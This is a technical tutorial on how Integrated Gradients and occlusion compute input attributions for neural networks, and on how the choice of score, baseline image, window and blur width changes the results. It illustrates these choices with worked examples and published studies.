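# Choosing baselines and perturbation sizes when computing input attributions for neural networks

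## How Integrated Gradients and occlusion compute an attribution

An input attribution is a number that measures how much one part of a neural network's input contributed to one of its outputs. The part may be a pixel in an image, a word in a sentence or a measurement in a table. People compute attributions to find out what a network relies on. A doctor may want to know which patch of a retinal photograph led to a diagnosis, and an engineer may want to know whether an image classifier responds to the object or to its background. Two common methods, among dozens published, are Integrated Gradients (IG), which adds up the network's gradients between a reference input and the actual input, and occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how far the output falls. Users must choose settings for both methods, and different settings can produce different attributions for the same network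 and input.

### Model, score and attribution

For computing attributions, a trained network is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the input features, and returns one or more numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, because each pixel has three colour values. Users often add up the three attributions for each pixel and display the totals as a heatmap.

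An attribution explains a single number, the score, written f(x). A classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, so the user first picks a class, usually the one the network predicted. There are then two candidates for the score. The last layer of the network produces an unbounded number for each class, the logit z_c, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

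y_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_k))

The literature computes attributions for both probabilities and logits. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, defines attribution for a function with values between 0 and 1, such as a probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit.

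Attributions can differ considerably depending on whether the score is a logit or a probability. If a feature raises the logit of every class by 5, the probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The feature therefore gets a credit of 5 if the score is a logit and no credit if it is a probability. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) use this fact to argue for probabilities. Two networks can produce identical probabilities but have very different logit gradients, so their attributions would differ for no reason visible in their predictions. They recommend probabilities for methods like IG, but allow that logits may suit methods that use the gradient at a single point. However, in the measurements reported in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation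 of Attributions* (2024), integration-based methods performed better on logits. Lerma and Lucas's mathematical point is sound, but it counts against logits only if the probabilities are taken to be the network's real output. Neither choice looks like a mistake on this evidence, but the size of an attribution for a logit cannot be compared with the size of one for a probability, because they have different units.

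### Why the gradient alone is not enough

The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is one measure of a feature's contribution. It is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly. In a linear model, the gradient is the feature's coefficient, and practitioners routinely multiply coefficients by feature values to see how much each feature contributed to a prediction. In a deep network, the gradient describes only how the score behaves near the input, where the score may have levelled off.

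Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Here ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At the input x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient times the input is also zero. This attribution is wrong, because x is the only variable and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the score from 0 to 1.

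This flattening is called saturation, and softmax makes it common. The derivative of a class's probability y_c with respect to its own logit is y_c(1 − y_c). This falls from 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 to about 0.01 when it is 0.99, so the gradient used to explain a prediction shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident.

### Integrated Gradients

IG gets around saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input. For images the baseline might be an entirely black picture. With x for the input and x′ for the baseline, the attribution of feature i is

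IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average of feature i's gradient along that line, and xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the feature's total change. Their product is the change in score due to feature i along the line. A feature whose value equals its baseline value therefore gets an attribution of exactly zero, regardless of how the score depends on it.

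In the one-variable example with baseline 0 and input 2, the feature changes by 2. Its gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average gradient is ½. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in the score.

The match is no accident. IG satisfies a property called completeness:

IG₁(x) + IG₂(x) + … + IGₙ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

By the chain rule, the Integrated Gradients attributions sum to the integral of the score's rate of change along the line from the baseline to the input, which equals the total change in the score. If the score at the baseline is close to zero, the attributions divide up the score itself. Sundararajan and colleagues apply this to a chemistry model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the score, and all other pairs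 for −3%. Plain gradients do not support such percentages, because their sum has no fixed relationship to the score.

Attributions computed along any smooth path from the baseline to the input satisfy completeness, but the path affects how the total is divided among the features. The argument for the straight line is symmetry. Two features may be interchangeable in the function, with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives such features equal attributions. Economists know the formula as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, a 1974 rule for dividing the cost of a joint project among participants according to their demands.

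A computer usually cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient over a finite number of points on the line, called integration steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in score, as completeness requires, there were too few steps.

The baseline has no such check. IG attributes the difference between the model's scores at the input and at the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the difference being attributed. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers this a possible advantage of the method because an explicit baseline "states the question being asked".

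### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients at all, only the ability to run the model. The user replaces a region R of the input with something else, runs the model again and takes the drop in the score as the attribution of the region:

attribution of R = f(x) − f(x with R replaced)

A positive number means that the region supported the score, and a negative number means that the score rose once the region was gone.

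To cover a whole input, the user repeats this at many positions and chooses three settings. The window is the region replaced in one step, such as a square of pixels. The stride is how far the window moves between steps. The fill is the content that replaces what the window covers. All three are parameters in Captum, an open-source attribution library for PyTorch, which calls the fill `baselines`. The stride may not exceed the window, because some features would then never be covered. When windows overlap, Captum gives each feature the average of the drops from all the windows that covered it. The example in PyTorch's *Captum Recipe* uses a window of 45 by 45 pixels, a stride of 9 and a fill of zero, which appears grey because the preprocessing has shifted the colour values. Each pixel away from the edges is then covered by 25 different windows, so its attribution is the mean of 25 drops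 and also reflects the pixels around it.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced occlusion for image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, and theirs is still its best-known use. They wanted to know whether their classifier located the object in a photograph or only used the surroundings. The classifier was an eight-layer network trained on 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. They slid a grey square over test images and recorded the top predicted class and the probability of the correct class at each position. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square covered the face but not the ball, the top label became "tennis ball". On a picture of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, even though the most active group of units in the last convolutional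 layer responded to lettering on the bodywork.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects. The "tennis ball" result is the most persuasive evidence, because the prediction switched to another object still in view, which a grey patch would not obviously cause just by disturbing the image. But they show only three photographs and give neither the size of the square nor its stride, so readers can't tell how much the maps depend on those settings.

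### Why the two methods disagree

IG and occlusion can give different attributions even with the same reference values. A simple example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the score is 6.

For IG with baseline (0, 0), the line from baseline to input is (2α, 3α). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which grows from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the distance 2 gives x₁ an attribution of 3. The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and multiplying by the distance 3 gives x₂ an attribution of 3 as well. The two attributions sum to 6, as completeness requires.

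For a model that outputs x₁ × x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, occlusion with a fill of zero gives each feature an attribution of 6, because covering either one lowers the output from 6 to 0. Covering both also lowers the output by 6, so the separate attributions add up to 12, twice that drop.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the discrepancy by rewriting the occlusion of a single feature as an integral of the same form as IG, in which the attribution is the distance the feature moves times its average gradient along a line. The two methods use different lines. Occluding x₁ corresponds to the line from (0, 3) to (2, 3), on which x₂ stays at its full value, so the gradient is 3 throughout and the attribution is 2 × 3 = 6. IG moves all the features together, so it averages the gradient for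 x₁ while x₂ is still increasing to its full value.

The two methods can also be compared by how they treat interactions between features. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) expands the score around the baseline into a sum of terms, each involving one or more features. Both methods credit a one-feature term entirely to its feature. For a term that several features produce jointly, occlusion credits the full amount to every one of them, while IG divides it in proportion to the features' exponents. The paper's toy example is a network that recognises study rooms by the rule 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object is present (1) or absent (0). With all three present, the score is 5. Occlusion gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, for a total of 9. IG with an all-zero baseline gives the book 3⅔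 and the desk and the lamp ⅔ each, for a total of 5. The theorems assume a smooth function, so they are only a guide for networks with ReLU units, which have kinks.

Occlusion can also err in the other direction, by understating what features contribute. A two-variable version of the saturating function is f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At the input (1, 1), either feature alone is enough to hold the score at 1, so covering one at a time produces no drop and both get zero, although covering both lowers the score from 1 to 0. IG from (0, 0) gives each feature ½. The table compares the cases, with zero as both the IG baseline and the occlusion fill.

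| Function and input | Score minus score at zero | IG for x₁ and x₂ | Occluding x₁ alone, x₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3) | 6 | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
| x₁² × x₂ at (2, 3) | 12 | 8 and 4 | 12 and 12 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |
| 2x₁ + x₂ at (2, 3) | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 |

The two methods agree only when the model is linear. More generally, Ancona and colleagues prove that attributions can predict the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly. They also compared the methods on a real network. On an image of a handwritten zero, IG gave high attributions to the blank middle of the digit, while occlusion of single pixels did not. When they deleted pixels in the order of each ranking, the occlusion ranking changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the IG ranking had changed it more.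 They conclude that occluding single features better describes each feature in isolation, and that IG better captures the combined effect of many features. One image is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the hand calculations. It also suggests that part of the difference comes from window size, because a window that covers several features removes their joint effect along with their separate ones.

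### What the user has to choose

Sarpong and Commey write that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." For both methods, the user must choose the score, meaning a class and either its logit or its probability. IG also requires a baseline, or a set of baselines to average over, and a number of integration steps. Occlusion requires a window, a stride and a fill. Software has defaults for most of these choices. In Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the baseline is optional and the number of steps defaults to 50. In Captum's occlusion, the stride defaults to 1 and the fill to zero, and only the window shape has no default.

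## Deciding what the prediction is to be compared with

The baseline determines what IG attributions mean. It fixes the total that the attributions must add up to, f(x) − f(x′), and affects how IG divides that total among the features.

### One prediction, two rankings

The linear model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ shows both effects. Its score at the input (4, 1) is 11. Its gradients are 2 and 3 everywhere, so the attributions relative to a baseline (x′₁, x′₂) are 2 × (4 − x′₁) and 3 × (1 − x′₂).

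| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Total to explain | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| (3, −2) | 0 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| (6, −4) | 0 | 11 | −4 | 15 |
| (4, 0) | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The more important feature is x₁ with the baseline (0, 0) but x₂ with the baseline (3, −2). Both baselines score 0 and both sets of attributions sum to 11, so a user can't choose between them using the baseline score or the completeness check. Every baseline of the form (3t, −2t) scores 0 and gives attributions of 8 − 6t for x₁ and 3 + 6t for x₂, so a user can obtain any split of the 11 points by varying t.

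*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) gives the general attribution rule for linear models, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient and x′ᵢ is its baseline value. The usual practice of multiplying coefficients by feature values is the special case where the baseline is zero. Attributions also depend on the baseline when features interact. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) gives each feature ½, while (1, 0) gives x₁ nothing and x₂ the whole 1, though the function is again 0 at both baselines. Occlusion depends on its fill in the same way, since the drop in the score is measured against whatever the user put in the window.

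### Four baselines for one climate prediction

Mamalakis and colleagues found the same dependence in a network with 10,512 inputs. The network takes one year's surface air temperatures across a world map, from one of 80 climate simulations, and predicts that year's global mean temperature averaged over all 80. The averaging removes most of the chance variation between simulations. Given one simulation's map for 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C, and the researchers explained this prediction with four baselines.

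| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the attributions were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average map for 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| Map for 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average map for 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

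The Himalayas contribute strongly to the difference between 2022 and the nineteenth century, but they do not stand out when the baseline is zero. Tropical temperatures are far above 0°C and Antarctic ones far below it, so with a zero baseline IG multiplies the gradients in both regions by large distances. This is a simpler explanation for the tropical pattern in the zero-baseline map than the one Mamalakis and colleagues give, which is that the network has learned where the planet stores its heat.

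They repeated the calculation with Deep SHAP, another attribution method that compares the input with a chosen reference, and got almost identical maps for each of the four baselines. The differences between the maps therefore come from the baseline. The network is small, with hidden layers of eight and five units, and they suggest that the methods agree so well because its task is nearly linear.

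### A neutral score

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the score at the baseline is close to zero, so that a reader can interpret the attributions as shares of the score without thinking about the baseline. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for networks that detect patterns in molecules, justifies its all-zero baseline similarly, noting that all of its networks predict that no pattern is present when the input is zero.

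The neutral output differs between networks, however. An image classifier with a thousand classes should give almost any class a probability near zero when the image contains nothing. For a network that outputs a single probability to distinguish two classes, the neutral output is 0.5, and an output of 0 is a confident prediction of the other class. In the two-class case, a user who chooses a baseline with a score of zero is therefore comparing the input with a clear example of the opposite class, which may be useful but isn't neutral.

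A near-zero score is also easy to obtain from an unsuitable image. Sundararajan and colleagues warn about adversarial examples, inputs altered very slightly to change a network's output. A photograph of a microscope altered in this way can have a score of zero for "elephant" and so pass the check. If it were used as the baseline, the attributions for a photograph of an elephant would partly reflect the microscope's shape.

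### Absence of signal

For this reason Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal. A black image, for example, contains no objects. They argue that people blame a cause for an outcome by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline stands for the input without the causes.

The difficulty is defining missingness, or what it means for a feature to be absent. In the game theory behind IG's formula, a participant is either in a coalition or out of it, and the game has a value in both cases. Most networks, however, need a number for every feature, and any number the user supplies may already mean something. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical network that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar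 is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, IG gives blood sugar an attribution of 0, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

Any feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, a problem called baseline blindness. The choice of baseline can also give an attribution a misleading sign. Suppose that a network's predicted risk depends only on blood sugar and is 1.0 at a level of 0, 0.6 at 40 and 0.1 at a normal level of 90. For a patient at 40, the attribution with a baseline of 0 is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the dangerously low level appears to protect the patient. With a baseline of 90, it is 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5. Both numbers are correct, but a doctor would almost certainly want the comparison with 90.

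Some models have a learned representation of absence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model trained to fill in words hidden behind a mask symbol. The model's developers use the vector for this symbol as the IG baseline. The model saw the symbol at every position in a text during training, so it learned to treat it as "no information here". Models that only predict the next word lack such a symbol, and a vector of zeros is an out-of-distribution input for them. A trained mask seems the cleanest way to represent missing input, but users cannot add one to a finished model just by changing a setting.

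### Resemblance to real data

A network's output may mean little for inputs unlike its training data, which is a reason to choose a realistic baseline. For instance, the all-zero climate map was in neither the training set nor the test set. The network returned about 0°C for it, but its training did not guarantee a sensible output.

It is hard to make a baseline both realistic and free of signal, because real inputs nearly always contain some signal. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of networks that detect depression from electrical recordings of the brain, uses two baselines to cover both aims. One is a flat line of zeros, which represents the absence of signal. The other is random noise with the mean and variance of the training recordings but not their patterns over time. Neither is a real recording, which would have brought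 the signal of a person with or without depression into the comparison.

The average of real inputs may be an input that never occurs, so averaging does not solve this. Even with a realistic baseline, the points on the line between it and the input may be unrealistic. For example, the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and IG evaluates the gradient there too.

### A meaningful contrast

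*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) draws on social science research showing that people who ask for an explanation usually mean "Why P rather than Q?", though they often leave Q unstated. In its example, a classifier identifies a bird as a crow. An attribution that highlights the beak, feathers, wings and feet is a poor explanation of why the bird is a crow rather than a magpie, because magpies have all of these too.

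For IG, this is a reason to take the baseline from the alternative, such as a healthy patient's measurements, an average year, or an example of another class. Features that match the alternative get zero attribution, which was a fault in the blood-sugar example but is the purpose of the comparison here. The approach works best when features correspond one to one, as in tables and maps. Two bird photographs taken from different angles differ at almost every pixel, whether or not the birds differ. In medicine, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines an ideal contrast as a baseline that has a neutral prediction and matches the patient on everything except the smallest set of features responsible for the diagnosis.

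*IG2* (2024) shows the effect on a question about the name of a revolt, which the model had to classify as "entity". Ordinary IG gave the most credit to "what" and "against", which do not determine the class. With reference questions from other classes, every attribution highlighted "revolt" except the one whose reference came from the class "description". This only suggests that the baseline matters, because IG2 also replaces IG's straight path with a different one.

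The user can also put a contrast between classes into the score, for example by using the crow logit minus the magpie logit. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) classifies IG as a method for asking why the model made a prediction, without reference to another class, but this describes only its usual use. The user can choose which classes to contrast in the score independently of the baseline, which is the input used for comparison.

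A contrasting input has plenty of signal and often produces a confident prediction, so it usually fails the tests of neutrality and absence. The data alone also don't determine which contrast is normal. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes this point using Kahneman and Miller's norm theory, a psychological account in which people judge what is normal from their own experience. For example, a blood pressure that is normal for a clinic's elderly patients may be high for a student. The paper adds that practitioners also need systematic methods that don't ask each user for a preference, which is reasonable because an automated system can't consult the user before every explanation.

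### The Lorenz-63 experiment

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tests the choice on a system with known equations. Lorenz-63 is a simplified model of fluid convection with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Plotted over time, its state traces a butterfly shape. It circles one of two lobes, then crosses to the other at irregular intervals. Near the centre, a small change in x or y can determine which lobe comes next.

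The researchers trained a network to forecast x, y and z 0.25 time units ahead from their current values. It had three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 units, and its forecasts accounted for 99.99% of the variance in the test data. They computed IG separately for each of the three outputs and summed the absolute values to get one importance number for each input variable at each state. They then coloured the butterfly by these numbers.

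With the system's mean state as the baseline, the two lobes looked roughly alike. The variable y was the most important overall, x and z were moderately important on the lobes, and all three had little importance near the centre. The researchers then changed only the baseline, moving it to an extreme state at the far-left edge of the left lobe. The symmetry disappeared, and importance was now close to zero for states near the new baseline and grew towards the centre and the right lobe.

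They conclude that neither set of maps is wrong and that "only the question differs". One set explains why a forecast differs from the forecast for the mean state, and the other why it differs from the forecast for an extreme left-hand state. This seems right, since each set of attributions adds up to the difference it explains. But part of the difference between the maps would occur with almost any network, because attributions shrink as the input approaches the baseline. The researchers themselves warn that an "important" variable may simply be far from its baseline value.

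Mean-state maps can be correct for the comparison they are based on and still mislead a forecaster who wants to know where a small measurement error would change the prediction most. That is near the centre, where plain gradients are largest but the mean-state maps show little importance, so the forecaster should use the gradients.

### Is there a best baseline to find?

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue that each input has an optimal baseline, at least when the network decides between two classes. The baseline must lie on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5, and within the range of the training data. It should also be the closest such point to the input, because a line from a more distant point may cross the boundary several times and mix gradients from different parts of it.

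Their algorithm finds boundary points by repeatedly stepping towards a random training example from the class that the network currently considers less likely. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.5, and the user then picks the boundary point nearest the input. They tested it on four synthetic datasets, the largest made of simulated brain images with 5,290 features. In their examples, the optimal baseline gave only positive attributions, whereas other baselines gave both positive and negative ones. They treat this as evidence of reliability.

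The linear example casts doubt on that. If the sign of 2x₁ + 3x₂ decides the class, the boundary consists of the points (3t, −2t), and the one closest to (4, 1) is about (2.3, −1.5). The attributions are then 3.4 for x₁ and 7.6 for x₂. Both are positive, as they must be for every input with a positive score, and their ratio is always 4 to 9, the ratio of the squared coefficients. For a linear model, then, the rule describes the model and doesn't show what is distinctive about this input.

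The closest point also depends on the units. If x₁ is recorded in units a tenth the size, its value becomes 40 and its coefficient 0.2. The model's predictions stay the same, but the attribution of x₁ falls from 3.4 to about 0.05. Rescaling all features to a common spread would give a consistent answer, though this is one more choice the user has to make. Morasso and colleagues have found a good baseline for one question, roughly "what is the smallest change that would leave the model undecided?"

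Mamalakis and colleagues take the opposite view for regression, where the output is a quantity such as a temperature. They argue that the attribution task has no solution without a baseline, so the user has to state the comparison. They make an exception for classification because, in their view, the classes already supply the alternatives and a single baseline without information should suffice. This exception looks too generous, since many baselines can be equally neutral and still reverse a ranking, and the blood-sugar problem arises just as easily when the network sorts patients into "high risk" and "low risk".

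Sturmfels and colleagues compared several image baselines but did not conclude which was best. Researchers have since tried to make the choice less arbitrary, mostly by averaging over baselines or constructing sets of them, as *FRInGe* (2026) recounts, but someone still has to choose the set. The evidence favours making users state what they are comparing the prediction with. They should decide this before computing attributions, because otherwise they can try baselines until the attributions look right. The criteria of neutrality, absence and realism still help to rule out poor candidates for a given question.

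### Questions to answer before computing anything

1. **What is the alternative?** Complete the sentence "Why did the model give this output rather than …?" If the alternative is another class, consider using the difference between the two logits as the score.
2. **What is the score at the baseline?** Run the model on it and write down f(x) − f(x′). With the 2025 climate map the whole difference was −0.3°C, so even the largest attributions were small.
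3. **What does each baseline value mean in the original units?** Many pipelines standardise their data by subtracting the mean, and a baseline of zero is then the average case. Without standardisation, zero may be a fatal blood-sugar level.
4. **Which features have the same value in the input and the baseline?** IG will give them zero. That is right if the question is about differences from the baseline, and wrong if one of those values might itself be the reason for the prediction.
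5. **Has the model seen anything like the baseline?** If it hasn't, look for a realistic input or a trained mask symbol that fits the same question.
6. **Does another baseline fit the answers equally well?** If so, plan to compute both. A ranking that reverses between them, as it did between (0, 0) and (3, −2), means that the question is still too vague to have one answer.

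## Choosing a single baseline image for Integrated Gradients

After deciding what to compare a prediction with, the user of an image network must choose a specific image as the baseline. The usual candidates are a plain colour, the average of the training images, an altered copy of the input, and random noise. Some methods compute a baseline from the network itself. In the examples below, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness) unless stated otherwise.

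### Black, white and other plain colours

A black image is the traditional baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues use it for their image networks. They consider an image of pure noise equally free of signal, but suggest that black may give cleaner visualizations of edges.

The main weakness of a black baseline is baseline blindness. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in IG's formula is zero for a black pixel, so its attribution is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, which the image classifier Inception V4 identifies correctly. The attributions leave out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

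Completeness still holds, so IG divides the whole difference in score among the pixels that aren't black. The distortion also affects pixels that are dark but not black. If a pixel of value 0.02 and a pixel of value 0.9 have the same average gradient, the brighter one gets 45 times as much credit. A bright background can therefore stand out just because it is bright. This may be why the attributions for a goldfinch in the same article highlight the green background, although the network could also be using the foliage as evidence.

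A black baseline can also give attributions a misleading sign. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic eye disease and found negative attributions inside the lesions and positive ones around their edges. They concluded that the network focuses on lesion boundaries, but for dark lesions there is another possible explanation. If darkness at a pixel is evidence of disease, brightening the pixel would lower the score, so the gradient there is negative. The pixel is brighter than black, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is positive and the attribution is negative. If the baseline were the colour of healthy retina, the same pixel would get a positive attribution.

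Giving black pixels no credit is reasonable for a bright object on a black background, but not for a killer whale, whose skin is black.

A white baseline has the opposite bias. It assigns no attribution to the whale's white patches and a lot to dark pixels. A user who knows the object's colours can pick a baseline colour that does not occur in it, but using a different colour for each photograph makes the maps hard to compare.

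### When zero is not black

Many users who think they have a black baseline have a grey one, because they use a tensor of zeros as the preprocessed input. Standard preprocessing for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, subtracts 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from the red, green and blue values, then divides by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. After this step, zeros represent the mean colour of the photographs, a slightly warm grey. Black becomes (0 − 0.485) / 0.229 = −2.12 in the red channel, −2.04 in green and −1.80 in blue.

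Captum, Alibi and Google's PAIR saliency library, three open-source packages that implement IG, use zeros as the baseline when the user supplies none. Users normally pass them preprocessed images, so the default baseline is grey for a standard ImageNet network. It is medium grey for some other networks, which take pixel values from −1 to 1.

The table shows the effect on one red value, assuming that the gradient with respect to the normalised value is 0.5 everywhere.

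| Red value | After normalisation | Attribution with a tensor of zeros | Attribution with a black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.12 | −1.06 | 0 |
| 0.485 | 0 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.12 | 2.18 |

An all-zeros baseline gives the black pixel a negative attribution for the class and the average pixel zero, whereas a true black baseline gives the black pixel zero and the average pixel a positive attribution. The safest way to build any plain-colour baseline is to create the image in ordinary pixel values and run it through the same preprocessing as the input.

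### Shifting every image by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed that this kind of mismatch can change attributions even when two networks make identical predictions. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It classified 98.3% of test digits correctly. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and built a second network for the shifted digits by changing only the biases of the first layer. If a first-layer unit computes wᵀx + b and the shift is m, the new bias is b − wᵀm, and the shift cancels:

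wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b

All later values in the two networks are therefore the same, as are the predictions and gradients. IG still produced different maps for them when the baseline was all zeros, but identical maps when the baseline was black, set to the lowest pixel value in each version of the data.

For example, a network with one pixel x might compute the score 3x, which is 2.4 when the pixel is 0.8. Subtracting 1 from the data shifts the pixel to −0.2, and a network that computes 3x + 3 then gives the same score. A baseline of zero is black in the original data but white in the shifted data, so the attribution changes from 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6. A black baseline shifts with the data from 0 to −1, so the pixel is still 0.8 above it and the attribution stays at 2.4.

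The black baseline also failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard, rather than a single number, to every image. The checkerboard appeared in the attributions because a uniform baseline lacks it. They also calculated a shift of at most 0.3 in either direction at each pixel that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the attributions for a digit. The cat appeared with both the black and the zero baseline.

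Kindermans and colleagues conclude that attributions should satisfy input invariance, meaning that they should not change under transformations that do not change the model's predictions. Their demonstration is correct, but IG meets this requirement for any constant shift if the user applies the same shift to the baseline, because x − x′ and the gradients along the line from x′ to x then stay the same. In the checkerboard case, a black baseline becomes black plus the checkerboard. The practical difficulty is knowing which transformations the pipeline has applied. A viewer would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but, as Kindermans and colleagues point out, a similar error in an audio or language model could easily go unnoticed.

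### The dataset mean

The user can also choose the mean deliberately, either by averaging the training images pixel by pixel or by averaging everything into one colour. Each pixel is then compared with a typical value and gets credit for differing from it. Black and white pixels both have large factors, so the killer whale's back and its white patches can both show up. This baseline would work less well for an elephant, because its grey skin is close to the mean colour.

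For ordinary photographs, the two kinds of average are nearly the same. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, point out that objects appear in different places in different images, so the average of a training set often resembles a plain colour. The pixel-by-pixel average is more useful when images show their subjects in the same position, as digits, cropped faces and maps do.

Morasso and colleagues cite a benchmark by Arras and colleagues in which the mean image and the mean channel values gave better results than zeros. The benchmark's images are computer-generated scenes of coloured solids on a grey surface. A mean-colour baseline almost matches that surface, so Integrated Gradients attributes little to the background whatever the network does. This could account for part of the improvement. Photographs with varied backgrounds may not show the same benefit.

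### The image farthest from the input

The maximum-distance baseline sets each channel of each pixel to the end of the range farther from the input, which is 0 for values above 0.5 and 1 for values below 0.5. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* constructs it to remedy blindness directly, since the input and baseline always differ by at least 0.5.

The result is a negative of the photograph, in which the whale is white with black patches and its outline is still easy to see. The article itself objects that such a baseline contains a lot of information about the input, so the input is no longer being compared with an absence of information.

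The maximum-distance baseline also creates false edges. Two neighbouring pixels with values 0.49 and 0.51 look the same, but their baselines are 1 and 0. Halfway along IG's path their values are 0.745 and 0.255, so the network's input has a sharp edge where the original image was smooth grey. This baseline is probably most useful as a check. If a black area gets no attribution with a black baseline but a lot with this one, the zero probably reflects the choice of baseline more than the network's behaviour.

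### A blurred copy

A blurred baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights usually follow a Gaussian curve, and the user sets its width σ in pixels. The idea comes from Fong and Vedaldi, who blurred parts of images to delete them. It is appealing because heavy blurring removes information in a way people recognise, while keeping the rough layout and colours of the scene.

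With this baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the difference between a pixel and its surroundings. In a row of pixels that jumps from black to white, a simple three-pixel average gives

input: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1

blurred: 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, 1

difference: 0, 0, −⅓, ⅓, 0, 0

IG can therefore give credit only to the two pixels at the edge. A five-pixel average increases this number to four, with differences of −0.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With a blurred baseline, IG therefore misses smooth areas instead of pixels of one particular colour. The killer whale's black back gets credit along its outline, but little in the middle unless the blur is wide enough to mix in the water or the white patches.

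The blur width σ affects what the attributions explain. If σ is very small, the network still recognises the object in the baseline, so the score hardly differs between the two images and the attributions explain only the effect of the finest detail. The baseline approaches the photograph's average colour when σ is very large, and the attributions again miss pixels of that colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses σ = 20 in its tests and calls its settings "somewhat arbitrary". No published result establishes the best width. A sensible procedure is to increase σ until the score has fallen to roughly its level for an empty image, then repeat the calculation at half and twice that width.

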